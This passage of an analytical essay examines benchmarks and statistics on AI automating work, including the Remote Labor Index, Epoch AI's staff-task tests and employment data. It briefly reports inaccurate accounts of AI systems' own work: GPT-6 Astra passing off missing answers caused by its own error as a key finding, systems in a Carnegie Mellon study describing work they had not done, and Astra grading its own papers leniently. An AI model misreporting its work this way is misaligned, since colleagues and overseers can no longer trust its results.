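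In a November 2026 announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than other leading general-purpose models on the same harness, and better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The second comparison matters more because, if general models can overtake specialised ones, improvements in the models that write reports could also bring physical work closer to automation. Alex Albert of Anthropic predicted this when he wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the idea that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human expertise about a particular problem.

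A simulated robot is still easier to control than a real one, and nobody gets hurt when its arm swings the wrong way. The simulator can only approximate how cloth folds or how a wet glass slips, so a system may learn movements that work in the simulator but fail on real objects.

Anthropic also published a video in which Fable 5.2 controls physical robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture of a robot. Anthropic says the model improved even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained for. The video shows that these tasks are possible, but successful attempts alone do not show how often the robots fail or whether they work as quickly as a person.

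Doing a new task is also different from working in an unfamiliar place. A home-care worker goes into houses where the furniture, lighting and contents of the cupboards differ, and the person who needs help may be confused or in pain. To find out whether a robot could do that job, testers would have to take it to many unfamiliar homes, give it the same work as a person, and record its failures, the damage it caused and how often someone had to step in. They would also need to count the cost of the machine, since each additional robot has to be built, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. Neither RoboDojo nor Anthropic's video provides this evidence.

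Face-to-face work is hard to test even when it requires no physical skill. A GDPval grader can compare two written plans for helping a family but cannot tell which social worker the family would have trusted enough to let into their home.

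## The Remote Labor Index

Unlike GDPval, the Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, launched it in October 2025. At the time, the best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

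### The projects and the graders

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects from 23 of the 64 work categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, about as long as a typical job in a sample from Upwork. The median was 11.5 hours, and a few very long projects, of up to 450 hours, raise the average. The median price was $200, and the projects cost $143,991 in total.

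To collect them, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They added a few dozen projects from other sources, including work they found online. Every project has a brief, the client's files and the finished work of a professional. They left out several kinds of work:

- physical work, such as local photography;
- work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring;
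- teamwork, such as project management;
- open-ended, long-term contracts;
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results;
- software that graders cannot open in a web browser, such as desktop programs;
- most legal work, because the documents contain personal information;
- content writing, because AI could already do many of these projects.

Leaving out content writing makes the index harder than freelance work as a whole, while leaving out tutoring, teamwork and long contracts probably makes it easier. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

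The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. A grader studies the brief and both sets of files, then decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The graders do not use a list of criteria, because early trials showed that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. If the professional's work has a small flaw, they excuse similar flaws in the AI's.

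Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The organisers' other checks are better evidence that the grading was accurate. They re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that, with such a small sample, up to 5.8% of projects could still have been wrongly failed. At that upper limit, the best agent's true score at launch would have been about 8%.

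Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the organisers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them. Epoch AI labels the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info".

### Redesigning a flat

In one of the public projects, the client wants to redesign the bathroom of a flat and furnish the rest. The client provides a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements, and asks for:

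- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, samples of the materials and the 3D model behind the images;
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches;
- lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet-installation plans for one of the layouts;
- a clean tracing of the original floor plan, to scale.

These files depend on one another. If the designer misplaces a wall when tracing the plan, the furniture may not fit and the lighting plan will be wrong. The bathroom images also have to match the 3D model, because the client will choose a design from the images and a builder will need the model's measurements.

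The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three AI models delivered in 2026. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Claude Opus 4.8 did better and Claude Fable 5 did best, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model. Even so, the Center writes that a client would not have accepted Fable 5's work as finished.

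A project either passes or fails, so the automation rate can hide a lot of improvement. In one project, the client asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. According to Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index*, an agent tested in 2025 ignored the client's picture and sent two newly generated images of rings that did not match each other. In 2026 Fable 5 modelled a much better ring, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and this attempt also failed.

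To detect this kind of progress, the organisers also calculate Elo ratings from graders' direct comparisons of AI systems' work. At launch, newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, even though nearly all their work failed.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows the scores of the leading systems, with the number of successful projects out of 240 that each percentage implies.

| Reported | System | Automation rate | Projects |
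|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026, later revised | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
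| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's first score was slightly higher, at 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* in July. The organisers had tested the model on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score corresponds to 35 successes, and would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. Anthropic later restored access, and the revised score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240. If the earlier verdicts stood, Fable 5 succeeded on 3 of the remaining 22.

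The 41.3% comes from a results table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on 9 November. On the product page, Anthropic does not say who ran the test or graded the work, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. It marks its RoboDojo result as an internal run but does not mark this one. The index's organisers may well have been involved, since they hold the private projects and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, grades the work. But the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* does not confirm the figure, because it has Fable 5 in first place and no entry for Fable 5.2.

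If the grading was sound, the improvement is too large to be luck. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 35% to 48%. Opus 5.5's score of 21.3% is far below that range. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could be chance. Familiarity with the public examples couldn't explain the improvement either. The percentages fit a total of 240 projects, which suggests that the testers included the 10 public ones, but those could add only about 4 points.

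Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large and important, but also lists many tests on which the model barely improved. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, it scored 67.6%, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. One of the larger gains he lists is on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, where the best Claude score without tools rose from 49% to 75%. The index contains many design projects, so better design skills may explain much of the jump. A breakdown of the 99 successes by field would show whether that is right.

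At the launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value ($1,720 of $143,991), because it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones.

### Better models and better test conditions

The organisers changed the test conditions between October 2025 and July 2026, so the rise over that period reflects better elicitation as well as better models.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
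|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default for agents on Scale AI's desktop harness | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Command line, file editor, and generators for images, speech and video | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Harness | Scale AI's desktop harness, OpenHands or the agent's own | Claude Code or Codex, with control of the desktop |
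| Review | The agent checks its own work | A separate critic agent checks it |

Much of the work is hard to do without the software. An agent can write code that produces a simple 3D shape, but a ring or a bathroom is easier to model in a program such as Blender, where the agent can look at the result and adjust it. No such program appears in the descriptions of the 2025 setup.

A higher spending limit alone would probably have made little difference in 2025, when agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and none reached the $30 limit. They usually stopped because they judged the work complete. The critic agent addresses this problem by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic accepts the work or the spending limit is reached.

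Many of the early failures were ones a critic should catch. In a review of about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the AI's deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. But the most common problem, in 45.6% of cases, was poor quality, which an agent may be unable to fix even when a critic points it out.

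Nobody has published a test of one model under both sets of conditions, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from each cause. The Center for AI Safety writes that the critic improved results but does not say by how much. Rerunning Opus 4.6 under the new conditions would help answer this. Until someone does, old and new leaderboard entries are hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro's 1.25%, which The Decoder found surprisingly low for a recent model, might have been higher with a day's working time and the right software.

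Models are easier to compare when they are tested under the same conditions. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same time limit, applications and kind of critic. Fable 5 had a larger spending limit, but this was meant to offset its higher price, and the organisers set the limits so that models would seldom reach them. Most of the difference in scores therefore probably came from the model. The model would probably also explain most of the rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 if both had the same setup, but Anthropic's table does not specify whether they did.

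Better elicitation can also be expensive. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each successful project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. The actual cost was lower because few attempts reached the limit.

The organisers' own measure of savings, "autoflation", leaves out part of this cost. It compares the price of having professionals do all the projects with the price of using the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

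autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the professionals' costs)

Suppose an AI attempts a $200 project for $50. If it succeeds, the client saves $150. If it fails, the formula uses the professional's price and records no saving, but a real client would have paid $250 and spent time finding out that the AI's work was unusable.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace human graders. The judge was an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers set its pass mark using four earlier systems, so that it passed about 3% of those systems' projects, as human graders had. They then tested it on two newer models without changing the pass mark.

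| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). A good ranking requires only that better models tend to get higher marks. An accurate automation rate also requires the right pass mark, and the one that suited earlier systems was much too lenient for work that looked more convincing.

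The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weakness at using software. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake, the judge needed to open the 3D model and inspect its shape. An agent that struggles to operate a 3D program while doing a project will also struggle to use one while grading, so the AI worker and the AI judge tend to have the same blind spots.

This may also limit the critic agent, which needs the same skills to find faults. It can still be useful, because a missing file or a video of the wrong length is easy to detect. Approving a project is harder, because the judge has to be sure that no serious fault remains.

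If an AI judge graded Fable 5.2 and overestimated its score by as much as it did for Opus 4.8, a reported 41.3% would correspond to about 18% from human graders. There is no evidence that Anthropic used an AI judge, but a score without a named grader is hard to rely on. Human grading may become less reliable too. At the launch, graders took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, partly because most of the AI's work had obvious faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to need more time and to disagree more as those faults become harder to see.

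### Success did not fall on longer projects

METR's time horizon depends on AI succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the professionals, AI success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the hours increased.

The paper explains that many things besides the time a person needs determine whether a project is hard for AI. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can soon find out whether a real-time game is fun to play, but current models can do neither. Yet they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

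METR's formula gives absurd results for this pattern. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. If its success rate declined only very slightly with length, with a slope β of 0.1, a 15.8% success rate at 11.5 hours would imply a 50% time horizon of about two thousandths of a second. If success instead rises with length, the model would do better on projects longer than its time horizon than on shorter ones.

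Time horizons measured on METR's tasks don't predict these results either. On the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the success rate is about 57% for an 11.5-hour task and higher for shorter ones. Half the freelance projects take 11.5 hours or less, so a model on that curve should complete at least 28% of the set. Fable 5, a later model from the same company, completed 15.8%.

The evidence for a level success rate has some weaknesses. Professionals reported their own times, often in round numbers, and errors in those times make any real relationship between time and success look weaker. Times are missing for 16% of the projects. Opus 4.8 also had only 20 successes across all the groups. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that the pattern could change as models succeed more often.

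Even so, these results are a good reason not to use a trend in software tasks to predict when other work will be automated. A model that can complete a month-long programming task may still fail at an hour of music transcription. It may also complete some very long design projects well before its time horizon in software reaches that length. Forecasters would need a separate trend for each kind of work, and the last tasks to be automated might be short ones.

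### What a score of 100% would leave unproved

A perfect score would mean that, for every project in the set, an AI could produce work that a reasonable client would accept in place of a professional's. But a client who received the flat's plans would also want to ask questions, request changes and perhaps complain if the builder found that something did not fit. The standard instructions in 2025 told agents not to ask questions, and graders never see whether a bathroom works once someone has built it.

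Like GDPval's tasks, each project starts with a complete brief, because the organisers removed projects that needed further information. A perfect score would not show that AI could work out that a company needed a new product, persuade colleagues to support it, or take responsibility for it over several years.

Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. But they think that an AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would, unlike a calculator, probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared.

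As with the ARC-AGI puzzles, a high score might come from practice rather than general learning. Developers know which categories of project the index covers, so they could train models on thousands of similar commissions without seeing the private ones. To support the broader claim, testers would have to give the AI new kinds of projects that its developers had not prepared it for. Even success on those would not show that it could do physical work, such as installing a toilet.

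## Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, which compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, has also tested AI models on tasks its employees do regularly, grading the results by the standard it applies to people. It calls these tests the Epoch Automation Reports. Projects in the Remote Labor Index come with everything needed to complete them, but employees often have to find the right information and know how their organisation likes things done. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

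### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

The tests grew out of an experiment that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, describes in the organisation's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho argued that benchmark designers favour tidy tasks because they need to run and grade them quickly. He thought people could learn more by giving AI a few tasks from their own jobs and asking whether they would use the results. He picked three of his own that he expected to be difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI agent to do each one.

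The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had access to the academic paper and the original site. It soon produced a working website, but many of the new site's predictions were very different from the real model's, and Claude Code left out a feature for comparing settings.

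Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The first draft had no graphs and skipped some of the survey questions. It also explained one forecasting error by claiming, without evidence, that cybersecurity tests had received less public attention. Ho gave Claude about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch.

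The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to over 10,000 subscribers.

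Ho estimated when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than rebuilding the website, but he expects it will be longer before AI can write one well. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

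Ho would not expect to lose his job even if AI could do all three tasks by early 2029. He would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If Claude became better at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the staff would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the conversation. He warns that people who reduce a job to a few tasks and then predict when AI will manage those will expect automation too early.

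### Eleven tasks and an employee's standard

Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI expanded Ho's experiment to 11 tasks and six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the five areas the tasks came from:

- graphic design;
- short research reports;
- interactive data tools;
- research on AI data centres;
- research design, which includes planning experiments.

Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

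Epoch AI evaluated the models' work with rubrics that list what it would expect of an employee's work. A model's score is the percentage of rubric items its work meets, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. For one graphic, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch AI designer doing the same task made a clean, simple one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

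AI has already reached the required standard on one simpler task, basic chart-making. Epoch AI removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work. Epoch AI was therefore willing to hand over work before the model got it right every time, probably because a bad chart is easy to spot and replace.

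Removing solved tasks makes the average score harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on each of 11 others. Its average is about 68%, but this falls to 65% if the testers drop the solved task. If they kept replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the work. A running list of the tasks Epoch AI has handed over to AI would show that progress better.

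### The failed pilot experiment

GPT-6 Astra made its most revealing mistake while running a pilot experiment, a small trial to find problems before a full study. The experiment tested other AI models, and Astra had to set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce (a token is a word or part of a word). It set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer.

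Missing answers can badly distort a result. Suppose 60 of 100 runs gave the right answer, 18 gave a wrong one and 22 gave none. Counting the missing answers as failures gives a success rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 77%. Neither figure is reliable. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so they are more likely to use up the budget, and a model that reasons at length will lose more answers than one that replies briefly. The researcher needs to raise the budget and run the experiment again.

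Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This false conclusion was more serious than the bad setting, which was an error anyone could make and the kind a pilot is meant to reveal. Colleagues who trusted the conclusion might have designed the full study around a weakness the models did not have. A reviewer could not have corrected it by editing the report, because someone had to realise that the budget had caused the blanks and then repeat the runs.

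Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found similar problems in a larger test, according to the business site Inc. Russia. They gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems set by specialists from US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers the systems produced met all the specialists' conditions, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check. Most often, the systems described work they had not done. They also tended to check their results poorly and to document problems without fixing them. More time did not help much, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and still did badly.

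The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also one of the systems that wrote them. It found no violations in 11 of its own 15 papers, far more than for any other system. Human scientists always agreed with its judgments on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its judgments on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way

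Two models with nearly the same average score can differ greatly in how many tasks they can take over. A model that did seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and met no requirements on the other four would score 64%, and Epoch AI could stop doing those seven tasks. If a model instead met 65% of the requirements on every task, Epoch AI would still have to finish all 11. Fable 5.1 and Astra were much closer to the second case, because none of their work was acceptable without changes.

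The rubric items a model misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. If a rubric gives one point for the idea and one for the experiment, a model with a good idea but no usable experiment gets half the points, even though most of the work remains.

The gap between partial credit and finished work was very large on AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis. Models must complete projects that would take weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger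 ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reviewer may need longer to find these errors than to notice a missing file, so checking could remain slow even as scores rise.

Companies sometimes advertise partial-credit scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that this was a partial-credit score, and that it covered 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2. The lead therefore doesn't show how many more assignments Astra would finish. OpenAI also reported a stricter result, of the kind an employer needs in order to stop checking the work. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets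 and reports, Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts.

A score of 65% can also make automation look further away than it is. If one weakness, such as poor self-checking, spoils several tasks, a model without it might reach the standard on all of them at once. People still have to find and fix the mistakes in work that is 65% right, but they can hand over the whole task once AI does it well enough. Hong and colleagues think this threshold may explain why AI has had less economic impact than its benchmark scores suggest, and they expect much more impact as AI reaches it on more tasks.

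### The November models

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six models met the employee standard, so none was an acceptable replacement for Epoch AI's staff.

This result is compatible with Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch AI's tasks depend more on finding context and interpreting results than the index's freelance projects do.

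Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, was more impressed by Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He gave it a small keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked it to turn the keyboard into a game console. Fable worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games, all on the first try. He also told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about upcoming public projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

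Mollick's results are impressive, but he let the model choose which games to write and which business to start, so it could pick things it was good at. An employee usually has to produce a particular thing to someone else's standard, which is what Epoch AI tested. Mollick points out that his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

### One small employer as judge

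Epoch AI's greatest advantage in judging the work is knowing what it is for. Its staff can tell whether a chart would mislead their readers or an experiment would waste their time, while an outside grader with a rubric might miss both problems. The staff also bear the consequences if they accept bad work.

Epoch AI chose the tasks, set the standard and evaluated the results. Its employees may be inclined to find fault with a possible replacement, or to treat their own habits as requirements. For example, a chart that breaks Epoch AI's house style might be acceptable at another research institute. But the employees also gain from accepting good work, because it saves them time, and they did let Fable 5.1 make basic charts once it was good enough.

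The phrase "rejected or revised" also covers both a useless draft and one that needs an hour's editing. Colleagues revise people's drafts too, and Ho says he usually gets lots of comments on his. The models had one attempt and no feedback. Epoch AI could make the standard easier to interpret by giving several new employees the same tasks under those conditions and reporting how many passed.

Eleven tasks are also too few to detect small differences between models. If a model's scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average would be about 6 points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. The five areas also leave out much of what an organisation's staff do, such as hiring people, settling disagreements and raising money for research.

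Ho proposed that economists, lawyers, mathematicians and people in other fields repeat his experiment with three of their own regular tasks. This would reveal much more about which jobs AI can do, though the results would vary with each person's skill at using it. Ho spent less than about an hour on each task and acknowledged that people who use AI more might get better work from the same models.

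### Two other tests by insiders

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a more favourable picture of AI at work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

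Claude may well do more at Anthropic than at Epoch AI, because AI development includes a lot of programming, and Anthropic knows how to get the best from its own model. But the index measures who leads the work, while Epoch AI judged whether it could use the results. Claude could lead a project whose results a supervisor later rejected. Claude's share can also rise without Claude replacing anyone. If people lead 74 projects and Claude adds 26 that nobody would have had time for, Claude leads 26% of the total.

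The choice of rater matters too, since the AI judge tried on the Remote Labor Index was much too lenient. Anthropic's models were rating something different and may not be too lenient, but people who know the projects could check by rating a random sample of them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked such people to judge the results. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

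Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an unfamiliar approach harshly after choosing their own. Still, the agents succeeded at engineering but failed to produce acceptable research, which fits what Epoch AI found on its own tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that InnovationEval, Epoch AI's separate test of whether AI can automate AI research, has also produced an early answer of "No".

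AI can do much better at research when the result is easy to check. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by its third day. A mathematician can check such a proof line by line. A reviewer judging a study like those in the Kirgis experiment also has to decide whether the experiments answer the question and whether the answer is worth publishing.

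## Employment and output statistics

Epoch AI can judge AI's work for only one small employer. National statistics reflect the decisions of all employers, so they might seem the best measure of how close full automation is. If machines could do most jobs and employers used them, employment, wages and output should eventually change.

Economists distinguish between exposure, use, displacement and output. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and use is the work people give it. Displacement is the loss of paid work to machines, and output is the value of everything the economy produces. Suppose AI could do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks and she gives it three. Her employer might then dismiss her, take on more clients, or leave a retiring colleague's post empty. Her exposure is the same in all three cases, but the effects on employment and output differ.

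### Exposure and use

Exposure estimates usually start from a list of tasks such as O\*NET, the US database that OpenAI used for GDPval. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) describe a common method in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. A task counts in full if access to a language model at least halves the time it takes, and counts half if that saving requires extra software. If four of a job's ten tasks meet the first condition and two meet the second, its exposure is 50%. A job could score 100% and still need a person for every task, because a model can halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone.

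The Anthropic Economic Index estimates AI use from records of what people do with Claude. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat site, Claude.ai, and its API, through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. An automated system matches each conversation to an O\*NET task and classes the conversation as automation, where the user hands over the task with little further input, or augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude.

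By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. This figure is based on which tasks appeared in Anthropic's records, so it doesn't measure how many workers used Claude or how much of their work they gave it. The figure had barely changed since November, although a stronger model had come out in between.

The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on the product. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Five months later the API figure had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how the system classifies workflows. The amount of human input for the same task can also vary by product. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth,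 while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users on what share of their work AI could do on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the use Anthropic had recorded for their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. More than a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users are a poor sample of the workforce, because about 30% of them have computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Users with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the context.

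The US Census Bureau's surveys cover a much wider range of firms. About 22% of US firms used AI by July 2026, according to Mint's *AI impact on employment*. The share was 45% among information companies, 15% in construction and 8% in hospitality. These figures measure how widely firms use AI but not how much work it does, since a café that writes its menu with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with thousands of AI agents.

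### Fewer openings

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from a Stanford study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and a colleague. Their August 2026 update found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, as Kishan (2026) reports in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Payroll records reliably show who has a job, but not why an employer didn't hire someone.

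Remote work could produce the same gap even if AI had no effect. Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home on a computer, and employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners they rarely meet and find hard to train. Comparing office and remote jobs that are equally exposed would help to separate the two causes.

French vacancies fit this explanation less well, because demand has also weakened for experienced workers. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, jobs with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch than other jobs in the same sector. The gap was similar for jobs requiring less than one year of experience (14%) and more than four years (16%). The study found no such relationship before ChatGPT,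 but the researchers say they cannot isolate AI's contribution.

Other studies do find a difference by seniority. Kishan describes a 41-country study by Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink. At firms that adopted AI, senior employment rose 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell 3%. An earlier Harvard study counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to build generative AI into their operations. According to Hindustan Times' *Can AI replace junior workers?*, junior roles fell 7.7% more steeply at those firms than elsewhere over six quarters, mainly because they slowed hiring. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been changing their workforce for other reasons too.

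SunStar's *IMF* describes an International Monetary Fund study of more than 700 million job postings in 110 economies, which found that postings for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by nearly 10% relative to others. But the decline largely stopped growing once AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour. METR's time horizon has since passed 16 hours, so anyone using these postings to measure AI's ability would have missed most of that improvement.

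The overall employment figures have shown much less. According to Jacobs's *AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, researchers at Yale and Brookings found in October 2025 that the mix of US jobs was not changing unusually fast. In an executive survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, firms reported wide use of AI but almost no net effect on employment. Jacobs cites a British Standards Institution survey in which 39% of executives said AI had already led to cuts in entry-level roles. Both surveys can be right, because a firm that hires fewer juniors and more seniors may end up with the same number of staff. To estimate AI's effect on employment, executives also have to guess how many people they would have hired without it.

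### Agents and job postings

Borri and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI agents. They did not observe which firms used agents, so they inferred exposure from share prices:

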